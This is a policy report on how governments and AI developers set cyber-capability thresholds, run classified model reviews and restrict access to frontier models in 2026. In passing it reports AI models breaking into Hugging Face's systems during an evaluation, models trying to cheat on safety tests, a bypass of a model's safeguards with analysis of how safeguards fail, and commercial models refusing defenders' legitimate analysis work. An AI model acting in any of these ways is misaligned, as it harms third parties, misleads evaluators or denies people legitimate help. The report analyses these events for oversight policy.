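The rule's weakness is that nobody knows p or L with much confidence. It also gives a small chance of a national disaster the same weight as a larger chance of a modest loss when the expected loss is equal, and many governments would reasonably pay extra to avoid the disaster. The costs and losses also fall on different people. A developer loses sales when a government delays its model, while hospitals and their patients suffer the attacks. Jackson and colleagues point out that people exposed to AI cyber risk mostly haven't chosen it, and that what is intolerable is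 a question for society that statistics can't answer.

### Bayesian networks

The example made harm depend on a single fact, whether the model was above the line. Jackson and colleagues propose a fuller version, using Bayesian networks to set cyber risk thresholds. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Analysts give every node a set of probabilities that depend on its "parents", the nodes with arrows leading into it. The probability of any complete combination of values is then the product

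P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Π P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

When a new test result or a real attack changes what analysts know about one node, the software recalculates the others. Officials could then set their threshold on the probability of a harmful outcome and use the test score as one piece of evidence among several.

Jackson and colleagues illustrate the method with phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. Their sample network includes the model's command of language and the quality of a company's email filters, and its final outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. They cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on AI-written messages tailored to them, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. In the same study, an AI model detected about 97% of phishing messages with no false alarms. A threshold based on the click rate alone would have left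 out the improvement in defence.

Analysts can also change one node at a time and see how much the final risk changes. This could show, for instance, whether better email filters would reduce that risk more than restricting the model would.

But the phishing network is a toy example without validated probabilities, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that no standard method exists for deriving them from test results. Data on AI-enabled attacks are scarce, and security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports when doing so helps sell their products. Simple networks also tend to record only success or failure, which would discard the partial progress that a cyber range measures. For now, the method would be more useful for making officials' assumptions explicit than for producing a number they could defend to a developer whose model they had restricted.

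### Developers' own thresholds

Companies have faced the same problem in their safety frameworks, and few have solved it with numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Eight of the 12 scored 10% or less for stating capability thresholds in numbers. None expressed the risk it would accept as a probability multiplied by a severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate.

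The scores are based on companies' written policies, which may differ from their practice, and they predate Anthropic's revised policy of February 2026. There are also partial exceptions. Jackson and colleagues note that Magic, a small developer, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks. Meta's threshold includes finding flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more to find. OpenAI's 2023 draft suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people doing key cyber tasks, but the company later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why.

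OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in cyber if it removes obstacles to carrying out attacks at scale, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them. It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

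Neither definition contains a number, and words such as "reasonably" and "many" leave much to the company's judgment. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that the High threshold was vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also raised the concern that AI could greatly strengthen human hackers before automating their work, which the High definition might miss because it is based on automation.

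In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still unreleased. OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It was applying the cautious rule for unsettled results, taking burdensome precautions before it had established that Astra had reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also linked the need for stronger safeguards to a separate incident, in which other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

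On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model, based on automated tests and expert assessments. On the newer set of 20 Chrome flaws, Astra found and used two other, previously unknown flaws. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer; the browser only had to open a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

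These are much stronger grounds for concern than a score on a practice network, because the software was real and the flaws were new. Still, OpenAI reached its conclusion by weighing the evidence as a whole, and its announcement gave no score at which a model becomes Critical. The first part of the definition requires "many" systems, but the expert examples in the announcement involved one browser and one operating system. OpenAI may have had more evidence, but outsiders could not tell from the announcement how it had interpreted "many".

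The Critical level required stronger safeguards, and OpenAI released Astra after judging that those it had added were sufficient. When the company tested attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also uses filters and monitoring to catch requests that the model fails to refuse. But the announcement did not give a refusal rate that Astra had to reach, and Stelling and colleagues had found that no developer set measurable standards for such safeguards. A capability threshold is incomplete without a measurable standard for the safeguards it requires.

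Companies can also change their thresholds as their models approach them. On 18 August, between its two announcements about Astra, OpenAI said that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Such rapid progress is a good reason to revise a document from April 2025, and OpenAI still applied the existing definition in September. xAI's case is less reassuring. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cyber tests. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its final framework in August without those thresholds.

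## The classified United States test for covered frontier models

OpenAI published its definition of the Critical level, so outsiders could ask how the company had applied it to Astra. The American government's threshold has no public definition, but Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 establishes who builds the test, who applies it and what a developer may do before releasing a model.

### Who builds the test and who decides

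The order, as published in the Federal Register, gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The departments are the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks. They also had to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model and design a voluntary framework for developers.

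| Official | Role in building the test and framework | Role in the determination |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Joint lead, for the secretary of war | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Joint lead, for the homeland security secretary | Consulted |
| Treasury secretary | Joint lead | None stated |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, for the White House chief of staff | Consulted |
| President's science and technology adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
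| Director of NIST | Consulted, for the commerce secretary | None stated |
| Other Department of War representatives | None stated | Consulted as appropriate |

The order gives "such a determination" to the NSA's director, but the preceding sentence mentions both the threshold and the designation of models. Rosen and O'Brien, in *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, take this to mean that the three departments set the threshold and the director then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both decisions. The wording allows either reading. Under the first, the Treasury and CISA could at least object to a threshold they thought was wrong.

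The order gives no reason for choosing the NSA's director, but the most likely one is the agency's expertise and its ability to handle classified tests. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it significant that an intelligence agency leads instead of a civilian body such as NIST. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from May left the commerce secretary, who oversees NIST, out of that part of the consultation. The signed order gives NIST an advisory role, although its centre, CAISI, has experience of testing models.

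Developers and researchers receive the government's assessments only "as appropriate", so a developer might learn its model's full result, part of it or nothing. Ropes & Gray notes that a developer may not know in advance whether its model will meet the threshold, and that the public will not be able to comment on the criteria, though it usually can for federal standards. The order has no appeal procedure. Its final section states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use the order itself to challenge a designation.

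### A model's route to release

Suppose a developer has almost finished a model that it expects to be very good at hacking. Under section 3, it may ask the government whether the model meets the designation. If the answer is yes, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get early access so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

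The 30 days come before the model's release to partners. News reports have often described them as the 30 days before public release, which can be considerably later. If partners had the model for a month before the public, the public would get it about two months after the government did. But the order sets no minimum for either period, so a developer that gave the government access for three days would still comply. The order also sets no deadline for the government's answer.

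The May draft allowed up to 90 days, which some industry officials wanted to cut to 14, according to BGR. Trump postponed that draft because he disliked parts of it and thought it could get in the way of America's lead over China, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The version he signed set a shorter period, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

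Thirty days should be long enough to run a set of hacking tasks many times, but it may not be long enough to study a model's behaviour and safeguards as well. Theo Bearman, one of the IAPS researchers whom Rosen and O'Brien quote, argues that outside evaluators have already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time developers gave them. He also wants the framework to set clear expectations for what a developer does about the findings before it passes the model on. The order sets no such expectations, so if the NSA found on day 29 that a model could shut down a power company, section 3 would not require the developer to delay its release.

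The access period depends on a planned release, so a model that a company uses only internally might not enter this process. Joe O'Brien wants the NSA to consider such models explicitly. Developers often use their most capable models internally long before releasing them, and may keep some for their own research.

### The framework of August 2026

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete and had met its deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials briefed invited companies the next day. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended; other accounts add Google.

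Reports differ on how the meeting ended. Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026) said that the companies agreed to the arrangement. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. The companies may have accepted the terms informally without committing to submit any particular model.

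All that is known of the framework's contents comes from anonymous sources. In August, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. Its sources said that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk" was clearly defined. The executive order bases the designation on cyber ability alone and doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. The reported definition is therefore narrower than the order's because it excludes open models, but it may be broader if "national security risks" includes help with biological weapons, which Bearman had urged the government to take into account. The phrase could also be a loose description of the cyber threshold.

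The framework reportedly excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. A check before release would matter most for these models, since nobody can recall them afterwards. As Nolan pointed out, the exclusion also covers the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington. Excluding the Chinese models may make little practical difference, since their developers would be unlikely to give the NSA unreleased work, and the agency can test the published versions. The exclusion matters more for American companies that publish open models. According to Nolan, some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval.

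During the review, the framework requires secure storage for the model, detailed logs of who uses it and limits on employees' access. Axios did not specify whose employees, but Nolan took the limits to apply to the developer's own staff. If so, the review would also slow a company's internal use of any new model it submits.

Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing a model at that stage makes the result more relevant to the product people will use, since a later checkpoint can perform differently, as Claude Mythos Preview's did. But it also leaves the developer less time to fix a problem before the planned launch. Testing an early version and then repeating the main tasks on the final one would address both problems, though it would give the reviewers more work. Axios reports that the reviewers come from several parts of the administration.

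### What became public after August

Semafor reported that officials at the August briefing told companies they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. On 10 September, CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that companies at the briefing had not been allowed to scan or photograph the text and were largely relying on memory. They still didn't know exactly how to approach the government or who would review their models. One source said that, under the definition of a covered model, the government was trusting developers to know when they had made one.

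The same report found that the framework had no process for developers to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models. In October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices include notifying the government, which would help officials learn of another case like the Hugging Face break-in but doesn't ensure that the public hears about it.

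Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported a lawsuit against federal agencies and criticism from the group Protect Democracy. A coalition from the left and the right also called for publication, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed the unanswered questions, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

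On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits described in Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). By 8 November he had formally established a Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The force may influence decisions about models, but Executive Order 14409 gives the determination to the NSA's director.

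On 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director's office issued a joint statement that came closer to a public finding about what new models can do. The Paypers reported that the agencies had assessed the recent discoveries about cryptography with the companies involved and concluded that the discoveries posed no immediate and widespread threat. Its account mentions no threshold or designated model. As of early December 2026, the administration does not appear to have published the August framework or publicly named any covered frontier model.

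The government has continued to review models. It worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber, according to Forlini. Semafor reported that officials were expected to model the framework on reviews already under way. The public may therefore be using models that the NSA has designated, without anyone outside the process knowing.

### The case for secrecy

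A hacking test becomes less useful once developers know the tasks. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which develops tests with CAISI (now CAISSI), told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). They learn the particular questions without gaining the general skill.

An NSA test may also contain material that would be dangerous to publish, such as unpatched software flaws or the agency's own methods of attack. If the threshold were public, a developer might weaken a model on the tested tasks until it scored just below the threshold. Foreign spies could also use a list of covered models to choose which ones to steal.

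These are good reasons to hide the tasks and perhaps the exact cut-off, but much weaker ones for hiding the framework, which covers how companies approach the government, how the government protects their models and how it helps choose trusted partners. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the framework being unclassified did not mean the administration would broadcast the text to everyone, which is true but doesn't explain what harm publication would do.

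Scale's DualChem benchmark, which measures how models handle chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, shows how much testers can disclose without giving away the questions. Scale held back the data but disclosed that there were 600 questions, which subjects they covered and that the best of roughly 30 models were about 67% accurate. The NSA could similarly publish the kinds of system it uses and its token budgets, and describe the threshold in words. Outsiders still couldn't check the result, but they would know roughly what "covered" meant.

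### Proposals for outside checks

The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside experts to catch its mistakes. Models tried to cheat on AISI's tests, and they could do the same on a classified one. If NSA staff mistook an answer obtained by cheating for a successful attack, few people would be able to notice the error.

The order requires the director to consult other officials, but they only advise and may not have examined the test results themselves. The federation therefore proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These centres do research for the government under long-term agreements, and already have secure facilities and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they wouldn't depend on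 money from the developers they assessed. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

The federation acknowledges that the extra step would take time, and the access period is at most 30 days. The centres would also be more independent of developers than of the NSA, which is part of the Department of Defense. The department would choose the assessors and already pays for much of their work. The assessors could still find technical errors, but would be less able to resist pressure from the department. Bearman proposes access standards that would let qualified third parties test models too, partly because the government may be unable to keep up with the number of new ones.

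Early access could also give trusted partners an advantage over their competitors. A bank, for example, could have weeks to find and repair flaws before its competitors had the same model, and it would learn to use the model sooner. Ropes & Gray warns of a tiered system in which some companies get preferential access. There are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* suggested in September that membership might be among the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) found it unclear whether foreign governments could qualify.

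The federation wants NIST to publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria can allow for emergencies, and the government can publish them without naming the partners. That would answer officials who might object that they need flexibility in an emergency or that a public list would show attackers where to look for access. This reform seems easier than changing who runs the test, because it would reveal nothing about the tasks or the threshold.

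Section 3 also doesn't require reports to Congress. The intelligence committees can ask the NSA for classified briefings, so some elected representatives could learn about the test even if the public can't. But they would need to know what to ask, and most members of Congress don't sit on those committees. Brianna Rosen of IAPS considers balancing transparency, congressional oversight and national security important for confidence in the process. A regular classified report on how many models the NSA had tested and designated, and how many developers had declined to take part, would address much of this concern without revealing the test.

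Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would go further by placing oversight of frontier AI in a civilian-led federal framework, where she argues people can see and question it. A civilian agency would still need the NSA to help with classified tests and supply the technical evidence, but it could publish the rules and answer for the decision.

### How voluntary the scheme is

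Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to make a developer wait for approval. But the clause only limits how they may interpret that section, and another part of the order preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. In June the government had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, and section 3(c) doesn't prevent it from using such powers again.

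Ropes & Gray expects the scheme could become binding in practice even without such measures. When most of an industry joins a voluntary framework, others start to treat its terms as the normal standard of care, and a company that stays out may face informal pressure or damage to its reputation. The firm also notes that foreign developers may hesitate to give their models to an American intelligence agency because of national security concerns in their own countries. If customers came to expect the standard, these developers could find it much harder to meet.

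Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, has called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors. Others worry that it is too weak. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, and Semafor reported industry concern that companies outside the August briefing might not opt in because they knew too little about it. Both criticisms could be right, since a large developer that has seen the government restrict a competitor's models has good reason to cooperate, while a small one may not know what it is supposed to join.

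The best evidence that participation is voluntary would be a case where a leading developer declined a review, released a highly capable model and suffered no consequences. No such case appears to be publicly known, though the public might not recognise one while designations are secret.

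## Decisions about who may use a model

The American government made its most far-reaching access decisions of 2026 before it had finished its classified test. Between April and July, officials opposed giving one Anthropic model to more companies, forced Anthropic to withdraw two others, and asked OpenAI to hold back its next release. The evidence differed each time, and officials used a legal power only once.

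### Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave access only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits.

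Anthropic made this decision itself, as any company may with its own product. It cited the risk that hackers would exploit the model, which had found thousands of previously unknown flaws. AISI's test results were public by 17 April, when Fortune (2026) reported them and a planned meeting between the White House chief of staff and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The results supported Anthropic's caution, but neither the company nor the White House appears to have tied access to a particular score.

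Later that month Anthropic proposed adding about 70 organisations, for a total of about 120. The White House opposed the plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives security and computing capacity as the reasons. David Sacks, an adviser to the president on AI, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*. They were presumably worried new users would slow the service for existing ones, which included the NSA. That worry is reasonable for a customer, but it is unrelated to how dangerous the model is, so no hacking score could settle it. The reports don't mention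 any legal power to support the objection.

On 2 June Anthropic nevertheless announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries, more than twice the number officials had opposed five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) mentions several weeks of collaboration with the US government and others, but doesn't say whether officials had changed their minds.

### The export controls of June

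In the same announcement, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that general release of Mythos-level abilities would need safeguards that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. On 9 June it released a model of that class to the public. The company had doubled its safeguards staff in the month before the launch, so the work may have been nearly finished when it made the announcement, but the release is still hard to reconcile with that statement.

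Anthropic released its new model in two versions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Claude Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards that blocked requests for help with hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in collaboration with the government.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive suspending access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including its own employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive, and calls the order unprecedented.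 Law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes it as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

The department acted after the government learned of a report that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had published a new capability score. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* reports that the government said the method gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

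Anthropic disputed that the bypass was serious. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified several software flaws and in one case written code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tested whether eight other models could produce the same demonstration, and all of them could, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concludes that the method exposed only routine defensive work and no ability unique to a Mythos-class model. The company was evaluating its own product, and the Amazon report doesn't appear to be public, so outsiders can't check whether the comparison was fair.

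The company also objected to the precedent. It supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, the same standard would stop every developer from releasing new models.

The scope of the order is hard to reconcile with the evidence. The reported bypass concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. The order also distinguished between users by nationality, as export controls do, although an American criminal could have used the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Officials may have had evidence they didn't share, or they may have chosen the quickest legal tool available.

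On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, which Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) called "trusted" firms. About 100 organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that, in exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and deal with security problems in the models, tell the government about malicious use and help write standards for later models.

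Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases by the company's own measurement, but it also blocked more programming requests that were harmless. Anthropic said CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its opinion gives little support to the original ban. But CAISI doesn't appear to have published these tests, and the only account of its opinion comes from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

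### Ability and safeguards together

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, so a capability test with the safeguards off should give both about the same score. Anthropic still had good reason to treat them differently. Let n be the number of harmful requests that users make, f the share that get past the safeguards, and g the average damage that a successful request adds to what the attacker could have done with other tools. The added risk is then roughly

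R = n × f × g

A capability score is evidence only about g. Vetting users lowers n, and safeguards lower f. Mythos 5 had a high f but very few users, while Fable 5 had a low f but a huge number of users. The government could therefore reasonably let Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, return first.

A bypass suddenly raises f without any change in the model. R rises sharply if the bypass unlocks the model's full ability, as the government reportedly believed. Anthropic maintained that it unlocked only what weaker models can already do, in which case g is close to zero for those requests and the risk barely changes. A government with a threshold for capability alone would have had no more reason to act on 12 June than on 9 June.

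Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, AISI and private testers together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and none found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful uses. This shows that such a bypass is hard to find, but one may still exist. Safeguards that block most attempts can also fail against someone who keeps trying. If 1% of attempts get through and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Developers therefore need to notice repeated attempts, which is one reason Anthropic gave for keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days.

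### A common scale for bypasses

The industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass was, so Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It proposed scoring each bypass on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Widely available tools, including weaker models, can do the same | The bypass significantly speeds up even experts |
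| Breadth | It works only for narrow targets | It works for many targets or techniques |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is widely known and available online |

The Amazon finding would score low on capability gain by Anthropic's account and high by the government's reported view. The scale alone would therefore not have ended the dispute, but it would have shown both sides that the first thing to test was whether weaker models could do the same things.

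The proposal includes no weights for combining the four scores and no level at which a government should restrict a model. The companies drafting it have a commercial interest in setting that level high. The proposal's first criterion compares a model whose safeguards have been bypassed with existing tools, including other AI models. Jackson and colleagues warn that this kind of comparison can gradually normalise a growing risk. Discoverability can also change within hours if someone posts the method online, so testers would have to rescore a bypass as news spread.

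### The request to OpenAI

Before GPT-5.6 launched, two White House offices, one responsible for cyber policy and the other for science and technology, asked OpenAI to give the model only to a small group of partners at first. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that complying was the best way to get a wide release as soon as possible.

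The preview began on 26 June, and accounts differ on who chose the customers. OpenAI wrote that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Quartz (2026) reported that there were to be 20 partners and that Altman had told employees the government was approving access customer by customer. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026), an Associated Press report, also described the customers as approved by the administration. Being told who the partners were would have given the government much less control than the power to reject them.

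OpenAI published more test evidence than had accompanied the June export controls. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol, the strongest of three versions, performed about as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while using about a third of the output tokens. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete attack by itself. OpenAI rated Sol below the company's Critical level. The company had briefed officials on the model's capabilities, so these results may have influenced the request, but no public account mentions a score that triggered it. DW reported that officials feared foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could exploit the flaws such models find.

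OpenAI complied but objected to giving the government a lasting say in who can use new models. The company argued that such an arrangement keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as a temporary step while the administration developed its framework.

CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company the green light, and OpenAI announced a public launch for 9 July. A White House official disputed this, saying "No such permission is required or granted." The official was formally right, because OpenAI had never received an order. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limit as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's situation. But the request came within two weeks of the export controls on a direct competitor,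 and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had publicly written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A company in OpenAI's position could not refuse without risking a government response it couldn't predict.

### How much the test scores mattered

| Decision in 2026 | Who decided | Power used | Part played by tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit Mythos Preview to Glasswing, April | Anthropic | Control of its own product | Company's own findings; no stated threshold |
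| Oppose about 70 more members, April | White House | None reported | None reported |
| Bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Commerce Department | Export controls | Report of a bypass; no new capability score |
| Limit GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI, at the White House's request | None | Company's results; no stated threshold |
| Lift the controls, 30 June | Commerce Department | Export controls | CAISI tested the safeguards; results unpublished |
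| Release GPT-5.6, 9 July | OpenAI, after talks with officials | None, according to the White House | CAISI tested the model; results unpublished |

Government tests had a clearer role in ending restrictions than in starting them. In June, officials restricted models first, and tests then helped reassure the officials. Restricting first is quick, which matters when a bypass may be spreading. But developers can't prepare, because nobody has stated what test result would reassure officials enough to lift restrictions.

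The lack of a stated standard also makes it harder for the government to show that it treats companies equally. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* recounts that in February, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. There is no public evidence that the June order was retaliation. Sacks blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny, claiming that Amodei had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had created a cyber weapon. A published rule would let the government answer suspicions of bias by showing that it had applied the same test to every company.

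### What restricted access gains and costs

The best argument for restricting a model is that defenders can use it before attackers do. By June, Glasswing members had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. The owners of the affected software can repair these flaws before an attacker with a similar model finds them.

But finding a flaw helps only if somebody fixes it. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, says that by 22 May Anthropic had disclosed an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched only 75. Operators of industrial systems are slower still. A 2024 survey cited in IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* found that they applied patches quarterly or less often in most of the sectors it covered. A lead of seven months would give them time for about two rounds of patching.

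Restricting access also excludes many of the people it is meant to protect. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, but Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need such tools. In the first months, IAPS noted that the programme seemed to leave out major makers of industrial control equipment, such as Siemens and Schneider Electric, and that it was unclear how much help reached open-source maintainers. The expansion added power, water and healthcare organisations, which addresses part of this criticism.

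Safeguards can exclude defenders too, even when a model is on general sale. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's models, commercial models refused to help it analyse the attack, according to Aspen Digital. The company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead. A restriction can make defenders worse off if they have to wait for permission while attackers use downloadable models.

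The commercial advantage of early access is harder to defend when a selected firm has other interests in the decision. In June, Amazon was a Glasswing partner, its researchers reported the bypass, and its Bedrock service was one route to the GPT-5.6 preview. Nothing suggests that Amazon acted improperly, and it stood to lose sales because it also sells access to Anthropic's models. But overlapping interests like these strengthen the case for public criteria.

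Withdrawing a model after release can disrupt users who already depend on it. Aspen Digital reports that organisations now have to plan for losing access to frontier models. Delaying a release is far less disruptive, so it should require weaker evidence than a recall. The GPT-5.6 request is easier to defend on these grounds than the June controls, although an unfixed universal bypass could also justify a recall.

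### How long a restriction can work

In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. IAPS estimated that Chinese developers, roughly seven months behind, could reach that level by November 2026 or sooner. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once, which showed that it was getting close. By late November, however, AISI had announced no newer range scores that could test IAPS's estimate.

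A weaker model with good software around it may already be enough for some attacks. Aspen Digital cites the security researcher Niels Provos, who reproduced some of Mythos's findings with two older Claude models and better scaffolding. Aspen Digital concludes that restrictions may become less and less effective and that the government should give defenders models, tools and training instead. This is a stronger argument against long restrictions than against short ones, because a delay of a few weeks can still help if defenders use it to repair the most exposed systems.

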